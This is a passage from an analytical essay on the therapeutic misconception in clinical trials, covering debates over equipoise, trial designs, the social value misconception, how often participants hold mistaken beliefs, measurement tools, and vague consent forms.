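Franklin Miller, who later developed the fair transaction model with Wertheimer, thought that equipoise was itself a product of the misconception. In *A critique of clinical equipoise: therapeutic misconception in the ethics of clinical trials*, Miller and Brody (2003) argued that the ethics of research and of therapy are fundamentally different and that equipoise "should be abandoned". In their view, ethicists who require equipoise have assumed, like many participants, that an investigator owes the people in a trial what a doctor owes her patients.

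In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), Miller and Brody argue that a doctor's duty covers how she chooses a treatment as well as which treatment the patient gets. Defenders of equipoise would let her toss a coin and hand over a drug without knowing what it is, provided that it is no worse than the standard one. Miller and Brody say this makes her "nothing more than a medication-dispensing machine". No good doctor treats patients this way in a clinic, so if investigators had a doctor's duties, they could never randomise or blind anyone. Miller and Brody think investigators may do both, and conclude that their duties must be different from a doctor's.

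They also think that equipoise conflates the principle that a trial should address a question nobody knows the answer to with the principle that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A placebo-controlled trial of a new antidepressant can satisfy the first, because nobody knows whether the drug beats placebo, while violating the second, because other antidepressants already work.

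Finally, Miller and Brody object that defenders of equipoise judge the same risk in two ways. For example, one study might leave people with depression untreated for six weeks while scanning their brains to learn about the illness, and another might give some participants with depression a placebo for six weeks to test a drug. Defenders who apply equipoise only to the treatments in a study would reject the drug trial but might approve the scanning study, although going untreated carries the same risk in both. Miller and Brody think the drug trial should if anything be easier to justify, since people who take a placebo may feel better.

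This last objection is hard to answer, but the argument about the coin shows less than they intend. It shows that doctors do not normally choose treatments by randomisation, but not that patients always lose something by it. If nothing about a patient favours either drug, her doctor has little basis for an individual judgement. In the breast surgery trial the doctor has a great deal to base one on, and randomisation ignores it. People can also accept equipoise without making the participants' mistake. Freedman wanted investigators to tell patients that experts disagree, and nothing in his view requires patients to believe that a doctor chose their treatment.

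By 2007 Miller and Brody had moved some way towards the other side. They wrote that the distinction between research and care need not be a dichotomy, that people in trials are still patients, and that a doctor running a trial may have a duty to benefit them as much as the protocol allows. They left it to future work to explain how this duty fits with the rest of their view.

### The label "research"

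In *The Research-Treatment Distinction* (2013), Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues challenged the line between research and treatment for a different reason, arguing that the label "research" is a poor guide to which activities need ethical oversight. Ordinary care often rests on weak evidence and can cause avoidable harm, while a study comparing two standard treatments may add very little risk. This conflicts with the common assumption that research is riskier than care and less likely to help the patient. Hospitals also collect data systematically to improve ordinary care.

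How we distinguish research from care has practical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* gives the example of clinicians using a checklist, where the distinction helps determine whether they need their patients' informed consent. Faden and her colleagues favour a "learning health system", in which hospitals continually gain knowledge from treating patients. They call integrating research and practice "acceptable and indeed essential", in a passage that Heynemann and colleagues quote, but add that it requires a new ethical framework.

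Their argument works well against using the label as a measure of risk, but it does not show that research and care are the same for the patient. A doctor who prescribes a poorly tested drug in a clinic can stop it tomorrow and try something else, while a trial protocol may prevent that.

Experts also tell patients that trials are care, so a patient who says this in an interview may be wrong, but she didn't invent the idea. Heynemann and colleagues cite the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body that writes treatment guidelines, as stating that "the best management of any patient with cancer is in a clinical trial". The website of an Australian cancer centre carries the slogan "Clinical Trial Care is Good Care".

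### The same belief in two trials

Anna, who joined a trial of two standard depression drugs, is a good test of how far this view can go. Suppose her trial is pragmatic, meaning that it tests treatments in everyday practice. Her usual clinic runs it, and after a computer assigns her first drug, her doctor can adjust the dose or switch drugs as usual. Anna expects the treatment to help, which is reasonable because both drugs have helped many people like her.

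One speaker at the MRCT Center's 2025 meeting argued that the main purpose of a trial like this would be patient care, and that randomisation is what makes it research. Some presenters thought patients' consent would still be important because of the randomisation. The speaker's description fits most of what happens to Anna, since she would have been treated for depression anyway. But the clinic could have treated her without choosing her drug at random, and her belief about how it was chosen is still false.

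Mark's phase 1 trial is very different, especially if it is the first to give the drug to people. The escalation schedule sets his dose, and he can't take reassurance from equipoise. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, think that the idea belongs in phase 3, because equipoise requires even uncertainty between definite alternatives and there is too little evidence for that at earlier stages. Habets, van Delden and Bredenoord (2014), in *The social value of clinical research*, say that first-in-human research is not expected to benefit participants directly, so only its value to society can justify the risks. Mark might still benefit from the drug, but he has little reason to expect it.

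| What the participant believes | Anna's pragmatic trial | Mark's first-in-human trial |
|---|---|---|
| "This treatment will probably help me" | Reasonable | Mostly unreasonable |
| "Someone chose it to suit me" | False for the first drug | False for the dose |
| "My doctor can change it if it isn't working" | True | False within the trial |
| "I'm getting about what I would get in a clinic" | Roughly true | False |

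Whether these beliefs are true depends mostly on the protocol and the earlier evidence. The first depends on whether the treatments have already worked in similar patients, and the second on how the trial allocates them. The third depends on how much freedom the protocol leaves the doctor, and the fourth on what the patient could get elsewhere. A single change can alter whether a belief is true. If one of Anna's drugs were a placebo, she could no longer assume she was getting roughly what a clinic would give her.

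Calling a trial "pragmatic" doesn't guarantee any of this. A trial in an ordinary clinic could still fix the dose, and participants might be less likely to notice because the setting is familiar.

### Trials that learn as they go

Newer designs make it harder to judge from a trial's phase whether a participant's estimate of benefit is realistic. Some phase 1 cancer trials now add "expansion cohorts", further participants who join after the investigators have found a workable dose. According to Heynemann and colleagues' earlier paper, a review of phase 1 trials of targeted drugs between 2015 and 2018 found a response rate of 12.1% in trials with expansion cohorts and 3.8% in those without. Rates were also three times as high in trials that selected people by a biomarker, such as a tumour mutation that the drug is meant to target. The same estimate of benefit might therefore be far too high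 for someone who joined a phase 1 trial at the start but about right for someone who joined the same trial later.

Adaptive randomisation has a similar effect. The BATTLE lung cancer trial began by assigning people to treatments in the usual way. The investigators then changed the odds so that later participants were more likely to get a treatment that had seemed to control tumours in people with the same biomarker profile. A later participant who said that the investigators were trying to give her the right drug would be partly correct.

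A participant in a trial with adaptive randomisation would be wrong to think that anyone had considered her individually. The trial adjusts the odds of assignment for groups, and chance still sends some people to the treatment that is doing worse. Heynemann and colleagues warn that participants may think adaptive randomisation is mainly for their own benefit, though when they wrote, nobody had studied how well participants understand it. They expect newer designs to make the misconception more common while also making it more reasonable for participants to expect benefit.

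Other design features can justify particular hopes. In a crossover design, people who start on the standard treatment can get the new drug if their disease progresses, so they can rightly expect access to it at some point. But a modern design does not by itself show that participants benefit. A review of umbrella trials, which match people with one type of cancer to different drugs based on their biomarkers, did not find that participants had a better balance of benefit and risk.

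A belief that is true when someone enrols may also stop being true. Platform trials can run for many years, adding and dropping treatments. Heynemann and colleagues (2026) point out that standard care may improve during that time and leave the comparison group with an outdated treatment. They would keep equipoise as a central test for conventional phase 3 trials but add other tests for newer designs, including whether randomisation might send someone to an arm that investigators already suspect is worse. They also want investigators to tell people about any way of getting the new drug outside the trial, because a patient who joins to get the drug may not need to enrol.

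### Gene therapy in children

Therapeutic misconception can do more harm in first-in-human trials of gene therapy in children. Birko and Zawati's review, *More than one and less than many*, found 16 papers on the duties of doctors who run trials in this and neighbouring fields, but only one covered first-in-human gene therapy trials in children specifically. According to that paper, nobody can switch off edited genes once they are in the body, so leaving the study doesn't end the child's treatment. Taking part may also exclude the child from later trials, including trials of ordinary drugs. Parents who mistakenly expect a benefit may therefore give up a better chance later on.

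Ethics committees must also decide whether such a trial could help the child. Under US rules, the prospect of direct benefit affects how much risk investigators may expose children to and what kind of review the trial needs. Ross, one of the ethicists in the review, argues that phase 1 trials never offer this prospect, because investigators intend to measure toxicity and any benefit is incidental. Others disagree, including the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which has called phase 1 trials a real therapeutic option for some patients.

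Neither side can settle the question by appealing to intentions. Kimmelman, whom Heynemann and colleagues cite, points out that therapeutic intent differs from therapeutic benefit, which only evidence can establish. Participants can also have a real chance of benefit without therapeutic intent, as they would if a drug shrank tumours in half the people who took it but the investigators had only set out to find a dose.

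Drawing on Miller and Brody, Birko and Zawati argue that ethicists who worry about the therapeutic misconception and also insist on equipoise rely on incompatible assumptions. If investigators have the same duties as doctors, the argument goes, research is a form of therapy and believing so is no misconception. If their duties are different, there is no reason to require equipoise. Birko and Zawati would keep both concepts and have investigators think about the conflict without expecting to resolve it.

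Birko and Zawati support this with interviews of 30 doctors who do research at Canadian children's hospitals, many of whom seemed to see themselves mainly as physicians. One reading is that these doctors' patients can't have the therapeutic misconception, because therapeutic benefit really does guide their doctors. Birko and Zawati also mention the other reading, that the doctors share the misconception.

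The second reading is better, at least where the protocol is strict. A devoted doctor who runs a dose-escalation trial still has to give each child the dose the protocol sets. Parents who believe she chose the dose to suit their child are mistaken, whatever she hoped to achieve. The paradox arises only if the misconception is about an investigator's duties or intentions. Someone who defines it as a false belief in individualised care can accept equipoise and still find many participants who hold it.

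### Being wrong about the benefit to others

The beliefs discussed so far concern what a trial will do for the participant, but participants can also be mistaken about whether it will produce useful results. When Alan Wertheimer, Miller's coauthor, had leukaemia, he joined a trial on the best time to start treatment, partly because he wanted the results to help other people. The trial closed because too few people enrolled to give a meaningful answer. Wertheimer had not considered this possibility, and he later wrote that he might not have joined if the researchers had mentioned it.

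In *The Social Value Misconception in Clinical Research*, Earl, Dawson and Rid (2024) use his case to introduce a broader error, false beliefs about how much a study can be expected to benefit others. A participant may overestimate how useful the results would be or how likely the study is to produce them. The error matters most when someone accepts real risks for the sake of others.

The relative who thought that an Alzheimer's study could help others, even if it didn't help the patient, seemed to understand research well. But if the study was too small to show anything, she would have been wrong about the one benefit she was counting on. An account centred on personal benefit would miss this mistake. Someone who correctly says that a trial's purpose is to gain knowledge could make the same mistake. First-in-human trials are especially vulnerable to this problem because, if Habets and colleagues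 are right, only the benefit to others justifies them.

Earl and colleagues' clearest example is the drug company Merck's ADVANTAGE trial. Its stated purpose was to study the side effects of the painkiller rofecoxib, but marketing executives had designed it mainly to get doctors to use the drug. Merck's own head of research described it as "intellectually redundant". Anyone who joined to advance medicine had no way of knowing they were mistaken.

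The evidence for more ordinary studies is indirect. In a survey about HIV cure research, 55% of people living with the virus thought a cure was achievable within ten years, compared with 19% of specialist health workers. This suggests that patients may be too hopeful about the field, but it doesn't show what they believed about any particular study. Earl and colleagues also discuss plans early in the COVID-19 pandemic to infect volunteers deliberately to speed up vaccines. Of 1,911 people who had registered their interest, 95.9% wanted to help others and potentially save lives, but researchers didn't have a working method until large conventional trials had shown that several vaccines worked. The survey of these volunteers doesn't show how many had overestimated the benefit. Earl and Dawson had argued against such studies in 2020. Earl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically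 measured the misconception.

People can also make the opposite mistake. *Patient and Caregiver Reported Barriers to Cancer Clinical Trial Participation*, a 2026 review, reports that some doubt that taking part would contribute to science or help anyone, although this was generally uncommon.

Scholars disagree about whether the social value misconception can invalidate consent, just as they do about the therapeutic misconception. Bromwich (2025), in *The Social Value Misconception and the Ethics of Enrollment*, thinks it depends on what researchers do. Calling an early safety study "cure" research misleads people about its value, whereas the researchers Wertheimer describes left out information that participants don't normally expect to be told.

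Earl and colleagues also see a possible conflict with efforts to correct the therapeutic misconception, which tend to stress that research exists to help future patients. An investigator who tells Mark this corrects his main error but may lead him to overestimate the chance that the drug will reach those patients, since only about 14% of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. If the drug failed, his trial could still help other people by sparing them from taking it, but he may not have that kind of help in mind.

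## How common the misconception is

Published estimates of how many participants have a therapeutic misconception range from about 1% to 68%, though very small samples can produce higher rates. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, for example, reports that 12 of 15 people held at least one of two mistaken beliefs. Some of this variation reflects real differences between patients and trials, but much of it comes from what researchers counted and how they asked about it. One research group reported a very high rate and a fairly low one in two similar sets of cancer patients.

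### From 68% to 12%

Rebecca Pentz, a professor of research ethics at Emory University in Atlanta, led the first of these studies, published in 2012. Her team interviewed and surveyed 95 people taking part in phase 1 cancer research. According to Fox News' *cancer trial participants may have misconceptions*, the team identified people who confused research with medical care by asking whether the trial was meant to help research or to help the patient as a person, and whether the study or the patient's own doctor decided the patient's treatment. Of the 95, 31 answered both questions correctly. The rest, about two-thirds, counted as having the misconception, and the team later gave the rate as 68%.

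The rate would have been even higher if the team had also counted misestimation, because 89 of the 95 patients misjudged the risks and benefits. Fifty-nine gave themselves at least a 70% chance of some personal benefit, and the same number put their risk at 30% or less. But 29 people expected less benefit or more risk than the others did and joined anyway. Pentz told the reporter that her team could not explain this.

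In 2021 the group published results from a new interview designed to address the objection that patients misread the question about a trial's purpose. They interviewed 98 phase 1 patients, whose average age was 60 and about half of whom had a college degree. Interviewers asked whether the trial was mostly intended to gain knowledge or to help the patient, and then asked what the patient had taken that question to mean.

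| Patient's answer on what the trial mostly intends | Patient thought the question was about the study's official purpose | Patient thought it was about their own intentions | Patient was not sure what it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help research and gain knowledge | Understands the purpose | May or may not understand the purpose | Unclear |
| To help the patient as a person | Therapeutic misconception | May or may not understand the purpose | Unclear |
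| Don't know | Doesn't know the purpose | Unclear | Unclear |

Twelve of the 98 patients (12%) said that the official purpose was to help them. Another 24 were unclear about what the interviewers were asking, and the researchers could not classify them. The rate is 12% if all 24 understood the purpose and 37% if none did. Leaving them out gives 12 of 74, or 16%, but this assumes that people confused by a question about purpose understand their trial as well as the other patients do, which seems doubtful.

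The true rate could be higher than 37%, because patients who answered about their own intentions may also be wrong about the trial's purpose. The sample is also small. Twelve cases in 98 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, and that range doesn't account for the uncertainty about how to count the 24.

The group credits the extra question for the lower figure. This is probably part of the explanation, but the drop from 68% to 12% exaggerates the question's effect because the definition also changed. In 2012, patients counted as mistaken if they were wrong about either the trial's purpose or who decided their treatment. In 2021, they counted only if they were wrong about the purpose. The later definition therefore left out patients who knew the trial was research but thought their own doctor would decide their treatment, the kind of participant Appelbaum worries about most.

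Comparing the same people's answers before and after the check is a fairer test. The ALS survey did this, and its rate fell from 14% to 1.4%. Because the survey included only 72 people, the true rate after the check could be as high as about 7.5%, so the gap from the 12% may be smaller than it looks.

Neither of the Emory samples represents cancer patients in general. Mary Faith Marshall, a bioethicist who was not involved in the 2012 study, noted that its patients came from a single centre and were mostly white and affluent. The 2021 patients were 64% white, and 61% had a family income of at least $60,000. Several studies have linked less education to more misconception, so a poorer and less educated sample might well have produced higher rates in both years.

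### What goes into "about half"

Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, recruited 220 people from clinical trials at four US academic medical centres. Each participant filled in a questionnaire and was interviewed about their trial. In the interviews, 101 people showed evidence of the misconception. The published rate is 50.5%, which implies that the count covered 200 of the 220 participants.

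Psychiatric News breaks the 50.5% down by belief. Thirty-five per cent of participants were mistaken about benefit, 24.5% about individualised care, and only 15% about the study's purpose. These add up to more than 50.5% because some people held two or three of the beliefs.

The group that thinks the misconception is widespread got the 15% figure by interviewing real participants. Yet it is very close to the uncorrected 14% in the ALS survey and not far from the 12% in the 2021 cancer study. Both sides get similar numbers when they count only mistakes about purpose. The "about half" that Appelbaum often cites depends on also counting the other two beliefs.

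Sorting the main results by what researchers counted makes the spread look much less mysterious.

| What counted as the misconception | Rates |
|---|---|
| Wrong about the purpose, and read the question as intended | 1.4% (ALS survey), 12% (cancer patients, 2021) |
| Wrong about the purpose, with no check on how people read the question | 14% (ALS survey), 15% (interviews, 2012) |
| False belief in individualised care | 24.5% (interviews, 2012), 31% (225 people in 44 studies) |
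| Unreasonable or mistaken belief about benefit | 35% (interviews, 2012), 51% (225 people in 44 studies) |
| Any one of several mistakes | 50.5% (interviews, 2012), 62% (225 people in 44 studies), 68% (cancer patients, 2012) |

The rates rise fairly steadily as the definition broadens, but the studies also differ in their patients, trials and interviewers, so the definition may not explain all of the variation. Mistaken beliefs about individualised care and about benefit were both less common in the 2012 interviews than in the earlier study of 225 people, although much the same group ran the two studies. Better consent procedures, different trials or stricter coding could explain the lower rates, but two samples are too few to tell.

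Weinfurt and colleagues and *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* showed that misread questions could inflate the rows for benefit and purpose. The row for individualised care is much less vulnerable to this problem. It is probably the best single measure of how many participants don't know they are giving up personal care, and it puts the figure between a quarter and a third. However, those figures come from one research tradition, and Kim's group has not tried to reproduce them in the same kinds of trial.

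### What a questionnaire can detect

Long interviews with trained coders are expensive, so Appelbaum and his colleagues used the 2012 study to develop a questionnaire that could replace them. They asked participants how much they agreed with each of 28 statements. Then they used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together, and dropped the statements that fitted poorly. The ten that remained covered the same three beliefs as the interviews.

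One of the ten statements is that the study is designed to give everyone the type and amount of treatment that best fits their needs. Another is that its purpose is to provide each person with the best possible treatment available. Agreeing with either counts towards the misconception, so someone who tends to agree with whatever a researcher shows them would get a high score, whatever they believed about the trial.

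Appelbaum and colleagues tested the scale against the interviews. It flagged 72% of the people whom the interviews had identified as having the misconception (a sensitivity of 0.72), but it also flagged 39% of those without it (a specificity of 0.61). If one person were picked at random from each group, the scale would give the higher score to the one with the misconception about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

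How much a positive result means depends on how common the misconception is to begin with. Suppose 1,000 participants complete the scale.

| | If 50% have the misconception | If 12% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People who have it | 500 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 360 | 86 |
| Wrongly flagged | 195 | 343 |
| Total flagged | 555 | 429 |
| Share of those flagged who have it | 65% | 20% |

If 50% of participants have the misconception, roughly two out of three of those the scale flags have it, which matches the figure Appelbaum and colleagues reported. If 12% have it, the scale still flags 43% of participants, and four out of five of those flagged don't have it. A negative result isn't very informative at that rate either, because about 94% of the people the scale clears would be free of the misconception, compared with 88% of all participants.

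The scale is therefore a poor measure of how common the misconception is. If *p* is the true share of participants with the misconception, the scale correctly flags 0.72*p* of all participants and wrongly flags 0.39(1 − *p*), for a total of 0.39 + 0.33*p*. It would flag 39% of participants in a trial where nobody had the misconception and 72% in a trial where everybody did.

Researchers can in principle estimate *p* by subtracting 0.39 from the share flagged and dividing by 0.33, but the division triples any error in that share. In a study of 100 people with about 43% flagged, chance alone makes the share uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the estimate of *p* is uncertain by about 30. The calculation also assumes that the scale performs equally well in every group of patients, which it may not.

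A more basic problem is that the interview used as the standard is itself disputed. The sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the coders, and Kim's group thinks coders sometimes mistake hope for belief. If a coder wrongly judges a hopeful participant to be confused, the scale is marked right for flagging her and wrong for correctly clearing her. The scale could therefore be better or worse than these figures suggest, and no comparison with the same kind of interview can show which.

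Appelbaum and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the scale's predictive value modest and write that it "will not allow researchers to conclude definitively" that a particular participant has the misconception. They recommend using it to find people who may need more information about the trial. This is sensible because a wrongly flagged participant loses only a few minutes to an unnecessary explanation. Using it to exclude people from a trial or declare their consent invalid would be much harder to defend.

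### Pooling the studies

One response to small, conflicting studies is to combine them. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, from a search that ran to October 2013. About a third of the groups were in cancer research, and 34 groups consisted of parents or guardians who had consented for a child. Some results are below, with 95% confidence intervals.

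| What participants understood | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| That they could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| That they were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| No therapeutic misconception | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

The fourth row implies that about 38% of participants had the misconception, but Nguyen and colleagues define it as being unaware that the treatment might not succeed. This differs from all three usual definitions and is closer to what Horng and Grady call misestimation. A participant who believed that her doctor had chosen her drug, but knew that it might fail, would count as having no misconception.

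The rows for purpose and randomisation are more relevant. About 30% of participants did not show that they understood the study's purpose, roughly twice the rate in the 2012 interviews. Part of the difference may come from what counts as understanding. A participant who knows she is in research but can't explain what it is testing could fail a question on the study's purpose without believing that the study exists to help her. Similarly, the 48% who did not understand randomisation include people who had not taken it in as well as people who thought someone was choosing their treatment. But the table also suggests that about a quarter of participants did not realise they were in research. They can hardly know how research differs from care, and better wording of the purpose question would not help them.

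Fewer participants showed that they understood a trial's purpose when asked open questions than when given a choice of answers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that closed questions overestimate understanding, because people can pick an answer without much thought. Kim's group found that a closed question about purpose can underestimate understanding, because people take it to be about themselves. Both could be right, since a choice between two answers lets an uninformed person guess correctly and a well-informed person misread the question. Which effect is larger may depend on who is answering. Open questions can also underestimate understanding, because a participant may understand something and not think to mention it.

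Participants in phase 1 trials were less likely than others to understand the trial's purpose, and more likely to have what Nguyen and colleagues count as a misconception. But they were more likely to understand the risks and their freedom to withdraw. So findings from the phase 1 cancer patients in the Emory studies may not apply well to people in later trials, where risks and expected benefits differ.

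Nguyen and colleagues found no significant change in any component over 30 years, despite decades of work on consent. They suggest that understanding may have reached its maximum, trials may have become harder to explain, investigators may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. The last explanation is quite possible, given how much results varied between studies.

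The same disagreement limits how useful the averages are for judging a particular trial. The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the average across studies, and individual studies vary much more widely. Two-thirds of the groups had no reported trial phase. Only 79 of the 135 had information on whether the interviewers were also the trial's investigators, which could affect how freely patients admit confusion. The pool leaves out both the study of 225 people and the 2012 Emory study, so the averages can't be used to check either camp's calculations.

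In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires, excluding those that relied on interviews. The share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10% among 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group who answered questions about an HIV vaccine trial before they had consented. In a single Canadian study, it ranged from 20% to 66% depending on which trial people had been in, and some of them answered five years after signing the consent form.

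Understanding of placebos varied almost as much. The highest figure in the review's table is 87%, from a small US study. The review's text wrongly gives it as 97%, from a study in Botswana, but the table lists that 97% under understanding of purpose and shows only 64% to 65% for placebo and blinding. In most of the studies the review lists, about half or more of patients understood randomisation, which contradicts its conclusion that only a small minority did.

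In June 2025, PLOS One retracted a newer meta-analysis that seemed to show much poorer understanding. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* that 39.4% of participants understood randomisation and only 4.8% understood placebos. The editors explain in *Retraction* (2025) that the paper belonged to a series of submissions that raised concerns about possible manipulation of the publication process, and that these concerns call into question the validity and provenance of the results. The authors either did not respond directly or could not be reached.

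The figures from the retracted paper should not count as evidence for either side. The placebo result also looked odd because its confidence interval ran only from 4.4% to 5.2%, even though earlier studies had disagreed greatly. The interval in the 2015 analysis was almost 30 percentage points wide.

### The tools in 2026

Researchers still have no agreed instrument for measuring what participants understand. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies published up to March 2023, looking for evidence that each tool was valid (measures what it is supposed to) and reliable (gives consistent results).

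Only three tools met a high standard on both: the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire, the Participatory and Informed Consent tool, and the Process and Quality of Informed Consent instrument. The most widely used tool, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, had relatively weak evidence. Faisal and colleagues call this a "disconnect between psychometric rigour and common practice". They also found that developers seldom reported involving patients in designing the tools, which seems a missed opportunity when one of the main worries is that patients read the questions differently from researchers.

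The weak evidence makes some of the figures above hard to interpret. A Swedish cancer study that used the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire found that more than 80% of patients understood randomisation, one of the highest results in the 2021 review. The investigators may have explained randomisation well, or the questionnaire may have made the right answer easy to give.

Better tools of this kind would still not settle how common the misconception is, because they measure understanding of consent in general and may miss failures of appreciation. Many tests may also measure something other than understanding. In all but one of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, participants had to answer from memory, so a low score may only mean that someone had forgotten the information. In the exception, an Italian study, participants could consult the consent form, and correct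 answers about benefits ranged from about 35% to 97% depending on whether they had found the relevant passage. A high score on that kind of test may only reflect an ability to search a document.

Participants' own ratings of their understanding are not a reliable measure either. In the Argentine study, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on the questionnaire.

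### A study that could decide between the two sides

Appelbaum's group and Kim's group have mostly studied different people and asked them different questions. A decisive study would ask the same people about both purpose and method, in real trials whose protocols rule out individual treatment.

A study could measure how common the misconception is among patients invited to join randomised trials with fixed doses at several clinics. Researchers would approach every invited patient in order instead of advertising for volunteers, who may have fewer misconceptions, as Appelbaum pointed out. They would include patients who decline to join a trial. *Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* notes that researchers usually assess people who have already joined, which makes it hard to tell whether the false belief was related to joining.

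Interviewers from outside the trial would question people within a day of their decision and before any treatment. The researchers would also record the conversation in which the clinic explained the trial. Coders could then compare each belief with what the recruiter said, as well as the consent form and the protocol, which was impossible in the study of 225 people.

Patients would be randomly assigned to hear one of two wordings of the purpose question, much as Weinfurt and colleagues did with questions about benefit. Half would hear the usual version. The other half would first hear that the question is about what the researchers are trying to do, and that a question about the patient's own reasons will follow. Everyone would then explain how they had understood the question. If someone had misread it, the interviewer would clear up the misunderstanding and ask again. This second answer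 is the most important addition because it would show what the people who misread the question believe, which neither the ALS survey nor the 2021 cancer study could show.

The interviewer would next ask about the trial's method by describing events that could happen. One question might be, "Suppose your doctor decided that the other drug would suit you better. What would happen then?" A patient who is only expressing hope has no particular reason to answer that the doctor would switch her to it. If she does say so, the interviewer would ask how she knows. Coders from both sides of the debate would agree on the scoring rules in advance and judge the answers without knowing which version of the purpose question each patient had heard. They would put patients who contradict themselves in a separate group, since the two sides disagree about how to count them.

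The study would need only about 450 participants to estimate a rate near 12% to within about three percentage points, and about 900 to estimate a rate near 30% as precisely.

If Kim's group is right, clearer wording should remove most of the wrong answers about purpose, and few patients should describe a doctor choosing or changing their treatment. Appelbaum could accept the first result, but his position would be hard to defend if the second also held, because his evidence of false beliefs about individualised care doesn't depend on the purpose question. If a quarter or more of patients still described personal treatment after the interviewer had explained the questions, it would be very hard to keep attributing the misconception to measurement error.

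The existing figures suggest that the study would find few real mistakes about purpose and more about method. It would be less decisive about benefit, because coders would first have to agree on what each trial could reasonably offer, and for a new drug there may be no good figure to compare with a patient's hopes.

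## What produces the belief and what changes when it is corrected

Patients usually hear about a trial in a clinic, where until then everything their doctor did was meant to help them. Lidz, Appelbaum and others traced the misconception to this background in a 2015 paper, *Why is therapeutic misconception so prevalent?* *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, which has several of the same authors, describes patients as seeing a trial in a "personal clinical frame", in terms of their own illness and what they need for it, while investigators see it as the test of a hypothesis. Patients therefore understand even an accurate description of the trial as a description of care.

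### Facts in the wrong frame

One example is the woman who thought researchers would give the placebo only to people who might not need medication. She understood that some participants would get a placebo, but assumed researchers would choose them as a doctor would, by medical need. Thong and colleagues report a similar mistake among people with schizophrenia. When researchers described placebos to them as "sugar pills", some thought these were a medicine for diabetes.

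Patients can misread whole procedures in the same way. At the research clinic in rural Cambodia, staff went through an information sheet and asked for consent before they treated anyone. According to *Community perceptions, trust, and experiences of malaria clinical research and participation*, this gave people the impression that the doctors were attentive and communicated clearly. Participants also saw the study's follow-up visits as a sign that staff cared whether they recovered. So the consent procedure can make research look more like care, even though it should help people tell them apart.

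If the theory is right, a better explanation of one procedure shouldn't be enough to correct the belief. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* describes adolescents who considered a hypothetical trial of pills and injections to prevent HIV. The trial description compared random assignment to a coin toss, and the adolescents seemed to understand it well enough to refuse if they didn't want to risk getting the pill or the injection. Yet over half assumed that the investigator would put them in whichever group was best for their health. The paper suggests they may have assumed this because the trial description never explained how research differs from treatment.

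Almost any misunderstanding can be described as a fact in the wrong frame, so examples like these are a weak test of the theory. The evidence doesn't show more confusion among people whose own doctor recruits them, although the theory seems to predict it. In a drug trial for autistic children, Thong and colleagues report, 14% of parents who already knew the investigator as a clinician mistook the assignment for individual care, compared with 27% of all parents. Kim's group found no general association either in its sham surgery trials. Doctors who know a family may explain a trial better, or the family may feel freer to ask questions. The frame may also come from a lifetime of ordinary medicine, in which case it matters little which doctor recruits them.

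### Vague consent forms

King, Henderson and colleagues (2005) argued in *Consent Forms and the Therapeutic Misconception* that nobody can conclude that very ill patients hear what they want to hear out of desperation, as investigators sometimes claim, without knowing what the patients were told. They analysed 321 consent forms from 1990 to 2000 for gene transfer studies, covering over 90% of the eligible studies on file with the US National Institutes of Health. Nearly all the studies were early-phase, and about two-thirds were in cancer. Gene transfer gets more scrutiny than most research, so these forms should have been better than average.

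Most of the consent forms (83%) left the likelihood of benefit indeterminate, with wording such as "you may or may not benefit". King and colleagues call such statements truisms that would be just as accurate about standard treatment. Only 14% of the forms described a direct benefit as unlikely, and even among those for phase 1 studies, only 20% did.

Many forms were also inconsistent. In one phase 1 form, the section on the study's purpose included the hope of improving the participant's symptoms and prolonging their life, but the section on benefits said that nobody could predict whether there would be any. Fifteen of the 321 forms stated that the participant would not benefit, but nine of these mentioned a possible benefit in another section, leaving only six that consistently ruled out benefit from the experimental treatment.

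About half of the forms also used the word "patients" for participants in the study's title. King and colleagues looked more closely at 68 forms and found that every one switched between different kinds of terms for the gene transfer, often calling it an experimental agent in one place and a therapy in another.

The most damaging omission was the failure to explain dose escalation, the design used in Mark's trial. Of the 174 studies that used it, 85 had consent forms that did not explain it. If Mark had signed one of these forms, he could hardly have learned from it that the trial's schedule would set his dose. Horng and Grady stipulated that their three patients had accurate information, but many real patients in early gene transfer studies did not.

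King and colleagues read forms and did not interview participants, so their study can't show that vague wording caused false beliefs. But their findings make it hard to assume that patients held all of their mistaken beliefs before reading the forms. They suggest four reasons for the vague wording: carelessness, little guidance on how to describe benefits, disagreement about the best way to describe them, and misconceptions among the people who wrote and reviewed the forms.

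### Investigators who share the belief

Thong and colleagues cite a survey of oncologists that supports the last of these reasons. Among paediatric oncologists, 38.2% said the main purpose of clinical trials was to ensure that participants receive state-of-the-art treatment, rather than to improve treatment for future patients. About a fifth of other cancer specialists agreed. Among researchers in early-phase gene transfer, 46% expected their own participants to benefit directly.

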